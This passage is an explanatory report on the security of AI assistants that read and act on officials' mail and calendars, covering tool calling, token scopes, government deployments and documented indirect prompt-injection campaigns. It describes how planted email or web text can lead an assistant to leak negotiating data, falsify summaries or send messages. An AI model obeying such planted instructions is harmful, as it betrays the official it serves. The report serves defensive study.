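# Security of AI assistants that read and act on officials' email and calendars

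## What does an AI assistant do inside a mailbox and calendar?

An AI assistant for email is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It can read a person's mail, calendar or files and answer questions about them. An assistant that also takes actions, such as sending a message or accepting a meeting, is called an agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT both connect to office mailboxes, and governments have begun giving products like these to diplomats, legislators and senior officials.

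Anyone who knows an official's email address can send her a message. When an AI assistant reads her mail for her, strangers' messages also enter a system that has access to her mailbox.

A fictional ambassador is in the middle of trade talks. Each morning she asks her AI assistant to summarise the overnight mail and propose times for requested meetings. Her mailbox holds the ministry's negotiating instructions, including the terms she may fall back on if the talks stall, along with notes from colleagues and a lot of routine mail. This morning there are forty new messages, including one from a hostile sender who wants to read those instructions or mislead her about what her own side wants.

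### One request, step by step

The ambassador types her request to a model that can only produce text. The software around the model, usually called the application, handles everything else, including the connection to the mail server.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between the application and the model. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs (for a mail search, perhaps a sender and a range of dates). The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search mail" with last night's date filled in. The application runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which then answers or makes more tool calls. The ambassador's request will need more calls, one to look up her free hours and perhaps another to send an invitation.

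Ordinary software, not the model, accesses the mailbox, and a programmer can make that software refuse certain calls regardless of what the model outputs. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* has the application inspect and validate each call before running it.

The hostile message gets its opening when the search results go back. In OpenAI's design the application returns everything together: the original request, the tool descriptions, the model's call and the output of the tool, typically as a string of text for the model to interpret. The forty emails now sit in the same input as the ambassador's one sentence. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, write the input at step $t$ as

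$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the actions the model has taken so far, and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the observations, or what the tools have returned. The model's next action depends on all of $H_t$. So once the application has fetched the hostile message, its text stays in the input for every later step of the request, including the unrelated steps about meeting times. The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool.

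Some products retrieve data before they call the model. According to Microsoft, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot looks up relevant material through Microsoft Graph (the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data) and sends the model the prompt with that material added. Microsoft calls this step "grounding". Retrieving the data first makes little difference to the risk from the hostile message, because its text can still reach the model alongside the ambassador's request.

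An assistant can also take input from more than one mailbox. ChatGPT has accepted several Google accounts in the same conversation since 28 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). If the ambassador connects both her private and office accounts, a message sent to one can appear in the same conversation as correspondence from the other.

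### Three levels of access

A chatbot that sees only what its user pastes into it has no access to the user's accounts. If the ambassador pastes in a letter that contains planted text, the chatbot may give a wrong answer, but it can't reach the ministry's instructions unless she has pasted those in too.

An assistant that reads the mailbox works from text found by a search instead of text chosen by the user, so a stranger can get a message into the search results by emailing the user. This access can be very easy to turn on. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes a single on/off control for whether Copilot may refer to the user's work data.

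An agent can change a mailbox or calendar as well as read it. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* says that in supported shared or delegated mailboxes, such as one an ambassador's private office might run, ChatGPT can read messages, move them, mark them as read, and send plain-text email from the mailbox or on its behalf. On supported shared calendars, it can create, update, respond to, cancel and delete events. These actions depend on the organisation's settings, and administrators can enable read and write actions separately. Users may also have a setting, with options ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI warns that under "Allow all actions", which only some apps and accounts offer, actions may run without another confirmation.

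Two ministries can buy the same assistant, and one may let it only read email and calendars while the other also lets it act on them. An outsider therefore learns little from the product's name about what the assistant can do.

### Tokens, scopes and the private secretary

The application reaches the mailbox with an access token, a digital key that lets one service act on an account at another without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard behind these tokens, explains that people previously gave their password to any outside service that needed their data. The service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one service only by changing the password, which cut off all of them, and a break-in at any one service exposed everything the password protected.

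Under the standard, the ambassador signs in with her mail provider directly and approves the assistant's request. The provider then issues the assistant a token with a set lifetime and a set scope, which is the list of things the token allows. The mail server checks the token whenever the assistant presents it. Many applications also receive a refresh token, which obtains a new access token when the old one expires, so an approval she gives in March can still give the assistant access in June.

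Google publishes the scopes for Gmail, and a few of them show how widely they range:

| Gmail scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Send mail |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently |
| mail.google.com | All of this, plus immediate permanent deletion |

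Google has no scope that lets an assistant manage drafts without also letting it send mail. If an ambassador's office wants an assistant that writes drafts but never sends them, the assistant's own software has to enforce that rule. The same is true for a ChatGPT user who wants only summaries. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT requests Gmail's gmail.modify scope, which covers sending, so any block on sending comes from OpenAI's settings rather than Google's. Microsoft's permissions are more specific, with separate scopes for reading and sending mail, and for reading a calendar (Calendars.Read) and changing one (Calendars.ReadWrite).

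Microsoft also distinguishes between delegated and application permissions. With delegated permissions, an application acts for a signed-in user and cannot exceed that user's own access. With application permissions, it runs with no user present, and if it has the application permission to read files, it can read any file in the organisation. Copilot works within the signed-in user's access, so the ambassador's assistant cannot open mailboxes she has no right to open. This limit does not protect her own mailbox, which is the one a foreign intelligence service would target.

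A narrow scope restricts the types of action an application may take, but not the reasons for taking them. In Hardt's scheme, the server validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. The server cannot detect whether a "send" call originated with the ambassador's wishes or with a stranger's text.

An ambassador can give a secretary access to their Outlook mailbox by making them a delegate. Microsoft's *About delegates* describes three levels of access. A Reviewer can read items, an Author can also create items and change or delete the ones they created, and an Editor can change and delete the owner's items too. By default, according to Bemidji State University's *Delegate Access*, a delegate sees meeting requests and responses but no other mail in the inbox. When the secretary sends a message on the ambassador's behalf, recipients see both names, as Ablebits' *How to send Outlook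 email on behalf of someone (delegate access)* explains. Software usually starts with broader access. Its permission to read mail covers the mailbox, and Microsoft's *Configure API permissions* describes the sending permission as allowing it to "send mail as a user".

These differences are only defaults, though, and an ambassador can give a trusted secretary access to nearly everything. But the secretary answers for what he does. In *Prompt injection*, his series of posts, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing the trust, whereas an AI system cannot be held accountable. A secretary also knows who employs him. If a stranger's letter told him to copy the ministry's instructions and send them abroad, he would take the letter to security.

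### Indirect prompt injection, and what it can do

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it acts on them as if they came from its user. Untrusted content is any text the assistant reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Nearly everything that arrives in a mailbox is untrusted, including calendar invitations.

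The technique works because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are working on. An ordinary phishing email has to fool a person into clicking a link, opening a file or typing a password, and officials get training against it. An injected instruction targets the model instead, so it can work even if the ambassador never opens the message that carries it. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. A hijacked assistant may also recommend a fake login page to the ambassador, which is a phishing attempt from a tool she trusts.

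People also confuse injection with jailbreaking, so Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to defeat a model's rules, for example to get an answer the model would normally refuse. The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two in its taxonomy of attacks by who mounts them. The main user of the system mounts a jailbreak, while a third party mounts an indirect prompt injection, and the user is often the victim. One of the remedies NIST lists for attacks by users is to ban the user, but banning an ambassador would not stop a third party from sending injected instructions to the ambassador's assistant.

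NIST sorts the goals of indirect injection into breaches of privacy, integrity and availability. In a mailbox these become disclosure, falsification and disruption.

Disclosure means that private information reaches someone with no right to it. In the example, the other delegation learns the ambassador's fallback terms before she has offered them. The hostile sender can cause this only if the assistant has access to the instructions and provides some way for their contents to get out.

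Disruption means the assistant stops being useful, or starts doing damage, at a moment that suits the attacker. NIST's examples include planted text that gives a model a long, pointless task or stops it from using a tool such as search. An agent that can edit the calendar could also cancel the morning's session. The ambassador will probably notice if the assistant stops working, and she can still use her inbox herself.

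Falsification is harder to notice. An agent that can send email might send a reply in the ambassador's name that she never wrote, but even a read-only agent can give her a false summary. NIST notes that researchers have already made systems summarise their sources incorrectly and hide particular sources from the user, and that such changes may be too subtle for the user to see. If the morning's summary wrongly reports that the ministry has softened its position, the ambassador may concede the point herself in negotiations. Defences that watch an agent's tool calls would not catch this. One such defence, by He and colleagues, explicitly does not try to stop attacks that work through text alone.

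## Which governments have connected assistants to officials' mail?

The two clearest public cases are American. The House of Representatives offers some staff a version of Microsoft Copilot that can read their email, and a small federal trade agency uses Copilot to sort incoming messages. The State Department has a much larger deployment, a chatbot with more than 62,000 users, but it isn't clear from public documents whether it can read a mailbox. The European Parliament, by contrast, has switched AI features off.

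| Institution | Tool | Access to mail |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Can read mail and files |
| US International Trade Commission | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reads and sorts incoming mail |
| US Senate | Copilot Chat | None, beyond what a user puts in a prompt |
| US Senate | ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini | Unclear |
| US State Department | StateChat | Can draw on cables and internal files; mail unclear |
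| US State Department | Agents, from July 2026 | Will act for staff; mail unclear |
| US Defense Department | Agents built by staff | Unclear |
| European Parliament | AI features built into devices | Switched off in February 2026 |

### Congress

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot. The House's cybersecurity office judged that the tool might leak data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). Eighteen months later the House decided to give some staff access. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House had up to 6,000 licences for a year and that a limited number of staff in each office would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can sync with email and stored files. FedScoop's *House staffers will have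 access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) also describes a product that includes Outlook. Neither report mentions permission to send mail or change calendars, so the public evidence suggests that the assistant can read data but not act on it.

Offices could sign up from January 2026. By August about half the licences were in use and House officials had extended the deal, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

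House systems counted 182 million inbound messages and 51 million blocked ones in the first half of 2026, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Staff also removed 86,754 malicious messages from mailboxes after delivery. These messages had passed the filters, and an assistant connected to an affected mailbox could have retrieved them before their removal. The count doesn't separate prompt injection from ordinary phishing, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried to plant instructions for Copilot.

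House guidance, which The Washington Post obtained, forbids staff to put sensitive material such as constituents' information into a chatbot. It also forbids them to use AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. The rule about sensitive material is poorly suited to an assistant that reads mail, because a legislator's mailbox contains many letters from constituents, and Copilot could read them even if staff followed the rule.

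Software could enforce part of such a rule through sensitivity labels, markings such as "Confidential" that programs are meant to follow. In mid-2026 the House was still moving towards testing Microsoft's labels in production, according to its Chief Administrative Officer.

For now the House relies mostly on its staff to follow the rules, but most of those who spoke to The Washington Post said they didn't know them. Nobody the paper asked could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them. One Republican aide had exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. No official list of deployments would include that account, so the table above probably understates what assistants can already read.

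In June 2026 the House also released to all staff what its Chief Administrative Officer calls a "secure AI chatbot". It is unclear from that description whether the chatbot can read mail.

The House and Senate both use tools called Copilot, but only the House's version can look through an inbox. In March 2026 the office of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, which oversees the chamber's administration, approved Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise for use with Senate data. According to the memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless a user shares it in a prompt, and does not search email, shared folders or Teams chats on its own.

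The memo has no equivalent statement about ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT can connect to Outlook if an organisation's settings allow it, and the Senate has not published its settings.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the first tools the US Senate cleared for official data under a framework it adopted in October 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In 2023, the Senate had allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Neither chamber of Congress publishes a list of approved tools.

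No parliament had formally approved AI agents for internal use as of about April 2026, according to Aubrey Wilson in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures with technology. She presumably means software that works unattended, because the House already had Microsoft 365 Copilot and she calls Copilot in Outlook an "embedded agent". Her examples of unattended work include managing an inbox and sending replies. Wilson adds that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use agents to contact Congress, so some of the mail that Copilot reads in the House may come from other AI systems.

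### The State Department

The State Department launched its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said StateChat had roughly 58,000 users across more than 98% of some 270 missions and posts, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026) reports that it had more than 62,000 users by June.

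The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, describes a first version of StateChat that had no connection to any internal system. About 150 people tested it, and the department learned immediately that they needed to upload documents and reach department data. The department then spent about a year obtaining a security approval high enough for StateChat to draw on sensitive sources, such as cables (the formal reports that diplomats send home), internal reports, and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents.

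StateChat can therefore do more than a chatbot that sees only pasted text. The playbook does not list mailboxes among those sources, but it gives the sources only as examples, so it is unclear whether StateChat can read officials' mail. Mailbox access would matter because anyone who knows an official's address can send them email, whereas department staff write the cables.

The State Department wants to adopt AI agents next. In September 2025 its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said she wanted AI that would take actions for employees and do more than, for example, tell her how much leave she had left, according to Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025). Early in 2026 the department's latest inventory of AI uses still listed no explicitly agentic tools, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to 'roll out agentic AI'*. In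 April Ritualo said the department was at "an exploration stage" and called agentic AI "the executive assistant that we're looking at".

Ritualo's main example was moving house, rather than the mail and appointments an executive assistant normally handles. Thousands of diplomats change posts every two or three years, often with children and pets, and each move involves dozens of the department's systems. She ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions, though they might stress-test a policy. She also said employees would be responsible for their agents' actions and the department needed ways to monitor what an agent decided and why, FedScoop reports.

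By July, the department's exploration of agents had a budget of $17.3 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer upgrades across the federal government (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). The project covers help-desk work, research and scenario planning, and it will let employees build their own agents. By the start of October, the Fund had transferred more than half the money. The published outline does not mention mail or calendars, or specify which systems the agents may reach. A help-desk agent could need very different permissions from one that a diplomat builds.

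The Fund promises that a person will review "every automated decision". It is doubtful that agencies have the staff for that, since an IT official at the Agriculture Department has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). It is also unclear what counts as a decision. Sending an email surely does, but choosing which of forty messages to leave out of a summary may not, even though the omission could mislead an ambassador.

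StateChat runs on models from outside companies, and the State Department has already dropped one of those models, Anthropic's Claude, according to a headline on Nextgov's *State Department* page.

### Other American agencies

The clearest official statement that an assistant reads government mail comes from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small federal agency that investigates trade disputes. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails" among the agency's uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and gives the number of users only as between 1 and 100. Copilot has to read a message to judge its priority, so it has at least read access. The entry is too short to show whether Copilot also moves or marks messages, which would make it an agent.

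The Defense Department has many more agents. Its personnel built more than 103,000 of them in about five weeks in spring 2026, Wilson reports, using a Google Gemini tool that lets people describe what they want instead of programming it. Staff use the agents to draft after-action reports, analyse imagery, review strategy documents and process financial data. Mail isn't among these uses, but the list is short and covers only typical tasks, so some agents may handle it.

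A supplier's update can put an assistant on officials' computers without their government choosing it. On 14 April 2025, the California Department of Technology warned state agencies that Microsoft would turn on Copilot Chat for all of them the next day, at no extra cost, as part of the standard Microsoft 365 package (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Responsible Use*, 2025). Copilot Chat can't search mail in the Senate's configuration, so the change may have been harmless.

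### The European Parliament

In February 2026, the European Parliament told members by email that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work devices. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, which quotes the email, refers to tablets, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* also includes laptops and other equipment.

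The Parliament's technical staff had found that some of these features sent data to outside servers for tasks the device could have done itself, such as summarising email. The staff could not yet tell how much data the service providers received, and considered it safer to keep the features off until they could. They described the measure as temporary. Computing reports that ordinary email and calendar applications stayed in use.

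This decision was about where data goes, and the published extracts of the email don't mention planted instructions. Switching off the summariser also helps against those, because no AI feature then reads the mail, but members or their staff must read everything themselves.

The House and the Parliament both initially had nearly the same worry, that data would leak to outside cloud services. The House later bought a version of Copilot with what its announcement called "heightened legal and data protections". Such protections can govern what Microsoft may do with the data, but they don't stop a stranger from sending an email that Copilot will read.

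### Where classified material begins

None of the public accounts describes an assistant with access to classified systems. According to *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026), the State Department has approved StateChat for sensitive but unclassified information. The approval is at the "High" level under the federal information security law, the strictest of three for unclassified systems. The department says that without this approval, StateChat could have handled only non-sensitive material and would have lost much of its value. The Defense Department has authorised its staff-built agents for unclassified use only. The Senate memo permits "Senate data" without mentioning classification, and 404 Media notes that questions remain about how staff who handle classified information might use the tools.

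Keeping assistants off classified networks protects what is stored there, but a foreign intelligence service would also want much of the information kept elsewhere. Diplomats often handle unclassified information that still needs careful protection, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. If the fictional ambassador's ministry keeps her fallback terms on a classified network, an assistant in her ordinary mailbox can't read them unless a colleague discusses them in an ordinary email.

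### Reported time savings

The benefits of StateChat look substantial, though the evidence is weak. Users report saving an average of two hours a week, and the Technology Modernization Fund projects savings of nearly two million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. The fund also reports that the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week, or about one million hours a year, so the other half of the projected savings must come from less common uses or from growth.

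The department surveyed users in August and September 2025. Of the 3,700 who started the survey, 2,706 gave usable answers, and 90% of the regular users among them reported saving time. The average saving was 1.6 hours a week per task. Employees chose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. According to Smith, the department said that statistical inference from the results was not appropriate.

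According to Will, the Fund expects the new agents to save more than 100,000 hours a year once the project is fully running, and about $15 million worth of time in the first year. If they saved 100,000 hours in the first year, the forecast would value an hour of staff time at about $150, compared with about $47 in the StateChat projection.

None of these figures isolates the time officials save by letting an assistant read their mail. A government deciding whether to connect an assistant would need that number most, because connecting it exposes the mailbox. Some of the pressure to connect more systems comes from users. Some regular StateChat users who saved no time complained that the tool worked poorly with the systems they already used.

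## Who would attack an official's assistant, and has it happened?

Spies were breaking into diplomats' accounts long before diplomats had AI assistants. Four cases from 2025 and 2026, none of which required an assistant, give an idea of who the attackers are and how sure investigators are about that.

In August 2025, Google reported that hackers had targeted diplomats in Southeast Asia with malware disguised as software updates. About two dozen victims downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (2025). Google blamed UNC6384, a group it links to China, based on technical evidence. The prefix "UNC" marks related activity that Google has not yet assigned to a known group. Google said the campaign likely supported operations in line with China's strategic interests.

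The following winter, officials in Asia and Eastern Europe opened fake American policy briefings. The emails looked like routine diplomatic mail, and the documents imitated the summaries that the United States shares after high-level meetings. Opening the file was enough to infect the computer with software that secretly collects data. Dream, the Israeli security firm that found the campaign, thinks Mustang Panda, a group linked to China, was probably responsible, because the software, the bait and the servers resembled the group's earlier work. The headline of Hackread's article, *Chinese Mustang Panda Used Fake Diplomatic Briefings to Spy on Officials*, presents this attribution as certain.

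In May 2025, someone posing as a State Department adviser invited Keir Giles, a British think-tank researcher and expert on Russian information operations, to a meeting. During an exchange of more than ten emails, Giles handed over app-specific passwords, which let a program into an email account without the usual second login step. Google attributed the operation to a group it calls UNC6293. It linked that group to APT29, part of Russian foreign intelligence's hacking effort, only "with low confidence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Expert Falls Prey to Elite Hackers Disguised as US Officials*. Giles said publicly that he expected the thieves to doctor his correspondence and release selected parts of it.

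In July 2026 the European Union's cyber defence unit told national governments that "account takeover targeting high-ranking officials" was among the year's top threats. The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026) explains that the warning comes from an internal presentation Politico obtained and concerns messaging apps, not email. The presentation calls the attacks state-sponsored, but the EU has not named the state on the record. Dutch intelligence had earlier attributed campaigns on Signal and WhatsApp to Russia. It is unclear how many of the targeted EU officials, if any, lost control of their accounts.

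### What an assistant would add

Diplomats have to accept mail from strangers and foreign governments because an embassy could hardly do its work if it accepted mail only from known contacts. A hostile sender can therefore count on reaching the inbox. Giles often received invitations like the fake one, according to the Citizen Lab, the research group that investigated his case with Google.

In the cases above, the attacker needed a person to do something, such as open a file or hand over a password, and people sometimes refuse. Giles was suspicious enough to use a different account from the one the impostor had in mind. A zero-click attack on an assistant would not require the person to do anything.

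An intruder can also use the assistant to search the mailbox. A spy who steals years of correspondence has to work out what matters, and an assistant is built to do this quickly. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* warned that intruders with access to an organisation's AI systems could use them to find, collect and remove sensitive information at scale. It presented this as a possibility and did not report a case.

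The calendar is valuable in its own right because it shows where an ambassador will be next week and whom she will meet. Attackers already try to learn this kind of information from outside. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw them ask chatbots for the hierarchies of particular departments and for companies' relationships with outside firms. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer. Attackers would get more reliable answers to many of these questions from an official's mailbox and calendar than from a chatbot.

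Still, an attacker who can get an official's passwords or put malware on their laptop has little need to hijack the assistant. The passwords that Giles handed over gave "complete and persistent access", in the Citizen Lab's words, and malware on a diplomat's laptop can expose files that no assistant is connected to. Hijacking the assistant is more useful when the official is well trained, the laptop is well protected and the login is hard to steal. Foreign ministries take these precautions, so the assistant could become the easiest way in.

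### Planted instructions on the web

The best public survey of planted instructions outside research covers web pages. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Google first looked for phrases common in known injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage as part of the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. The Gemini step was necessary because most initial matches were harmless, many of them in articles and research papers about prompt injection.

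Some of the real instructions were pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or recommend their business, and some wanted AI systems to stay away. Most of the instructions had little to do with espionage.

Google found only "a small number" of attempts to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the attempts at promotion. Several other pages told assistants to delete the files on a user's machine, instructions Google thought were unlikely to work. Many of the people responsible seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Google concluded that attackers had not yet made large-scale use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

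Google's post reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give a total for any category, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. It also doesn't report whether any assistant obeyed the instructions on these pages.

The security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports and describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Google's results are better evidence that the traps are spreading slowly than that they are filling the web.

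By the summer, attackers were more clearly after money. In July another security company, Zscaler, reported websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. They presumably expect the technique to make money, but this is evidence of their intentions, not of any successful theft.

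### Planted instructions in email

A phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026 comes closest to the situation of an official with an assistant. The message Barracuda analysed contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader, which would lead to stolen credentials or malware, and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the reader had overlooked the message, these instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the message came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

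The sender and recipient addresses were the same, so the recipient may have worked in government too, although a sender can forge both addresses. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant followed the instructions.

The attackers in this campaign only needed the assistant to make a malicious email seem trustworthy, which even a read-only assistant can do without sending anything out of the mailbox. Barracuda gives another example in which an attacker hides text in an invoice to get the AI to add a false priority task to its summary, so that an employee will change a supplier's payment details and wire money to the attacker. For an ambassador, the equivalent could be a summary that puts a fake briefing at the top of the morning's reading.

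### Use by states and companies

There appears to be no public case of a foreign state taking over an official's AI assistant. The nearest example of text planted by a state-aligned group comes from an attack on one target in Ukraine. In September 2026 the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put text into its malware to stop AI tools from analysing it (The Hacker News, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*, 2026). The group wanted to disrupt the defenders' AI, not to read anyone's mail, but it evidently understands that text can steer a model.

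Google's two most recent threat reports focus on attackers' own use of AI rather than state use of planted instructions. The September 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the November edition reports that agentic threat activity has crossed "a significant threshold".

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the main cases from the November report, in which attackers run their own agents against a victim's systems. Suspected Chinese espionage groups are among those experimenting with such tools, and one group with links to China was building its own attack framework, probably for spying. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using one of these tools against government bodies and other targets since at least August. So some state hackers already know a good deal about AI agents, and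 they may not find it hard to go from running one to deceiving one.

In the most recent case, in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, admitted that it had put instructions to AI agents in the error messages of its official command-line tool. It asked the agents for the user's login name and internet address, along with the agent's task and operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). There is no sign that any agent complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data.

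The people behind these cases wanted quite different things:

| Who planted the text | Where | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Public web pages | Amusement, promotion, or to keep AI systems away |
| A few website authors | Public web pages | To steal data or delete files, often as an experiment |
| Fraudsters | Public web pages | Cryptocurrency payments |
| Phishing groups | Email | An AI summary that makes a bad message look trustworthy |
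| UAC-0099 | Its own malware | To stop AI tools from analysing the code |
| Alibaba Cloud | Error messages | Details of the user's computer and the agent's task |

A fraudster can plant the same text in thousands of places, make money if a few agents obey, and lose little if someone notices the rest. An intelligence service that wants one ambassador's negotiating instructions has a single target, and a failed attempt might alert her ministry, so it would have reason to prepare more carefully and use new text. The crude examples that Google found on the web are therefore a poor guide to what a state would send.

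### Rare, or hard to detect?

States have probably seldom attacked officials' assistants. Older methods still work, and have infected the devices of two dozen diplomats in Southeast Asia. Until recently, there were also few assistants to attack. The House, for example, began signing up offices for Microsoft 365 Copilot only in January 2026. The technique has also been unreliable. Google notes that even compromised AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions dependably.

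That last reason is getting weaker. Google expects more and better attacks because AI systems have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper. The Next Web reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they gave routine work to AI models. Google Cloud's forecast for 2026 called prompt injection a "critical and growing threat". The public evidence since then supports the claim that the threat is growing, but no case yet shows critical harm to a government.

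There are equally good reasons to think that an attack could go unnoticed. Researchers have mostly searched the public web, but an attack on an official would probably arrive in a private mailbox. The House's published count of malicious mail does not separate planted instructions from ordinary phishing. Google's scan began with well-known phrases, and the company admits that the scan could miss unusual ones. An attack may not even need a hidden command. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test in which Forcepoint altered an AI summary using only forged content in an email thread.

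An attack on an official's assistant might not come to light the way the known cases did. The developer who exposed Alibaba Cloud's instructions looked into them because his ordinary requests had started to fail, and Giles had a long correspondence with the impostor to look back on. An ambassador who receives a slightly wrong summary has no such clue. If her ministry did discover the attack, it might well keep quiet. The EU's warning about its senior officials became public only because a journalist obtained an internal document.

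A rough calculation helps to weigh the two explanations. Suppose each state campaign against officials' assistants had a probability $p$ of becoming public by now, independently of the others. The chance of hearing nothing after $n$ campaigns is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

Nobody knows how likely a campaign is to become public. If each one independently had a 10% chance, five campaigns would all stay secret about 59% of the time, but thirty would do so only about 4% of the time. On that assumption, the lack of public reports is decent evidence against widespread use by states, but very weak evidence against a handful of careful operations. A lower chance of exposure would make this evidence weaker.

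The lack of reported attacks up to the end of 2025 is probably better explained by their rarity, since few officials then had an assistant worth attacking. That explanation becomes weaker as governments give assistants to more officials. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google's security team already treats planted instructions as a continuing threat to users of its office software, and does not expect to "solve" the problem and move on. The companies that run or filter government mail can best investigate further, because they can search messages that web scans cannot reach. Regular counts of the attempts found in government mailboxes would be more informative than another survey of web pages.

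## Why can a received email or invitation give the assistant orders?

The model receives the hostile email in the same sequence of text as the developer's standing instructions and the ambassador's request, and it predicts what should come next from all of that text. The developer can train the model to obey the ambassador and treat the emails she receives only as information, but training only makes this behavior more likely. Nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence in an email from having the same effect as a request from her.

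Researchers at first paid little attention to this because they assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a stranger could attack a model remotely by leaving instructions in text that an application was likely to fetch. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. Their demonstrations worked on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. They also said attackers could deliver instructions by email, and expected attacks on personal assistants that could read and send it.

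### Labels inside the sequence

Developers label the ambassador's sentence "user" and the emails "tool output", and train the model to give the user more authority. A model that followed the labels perfectly would ignore a command in an email, however the sender worded it.

In practice, models infer the source of text largely from how it sounds, according to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates which label the model associates with a piece of text. They trained it on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they tested it on text that sounded like a user but was labeled "tool output". In one model, the probe rated this text 88% "user" and 9% "tool output".

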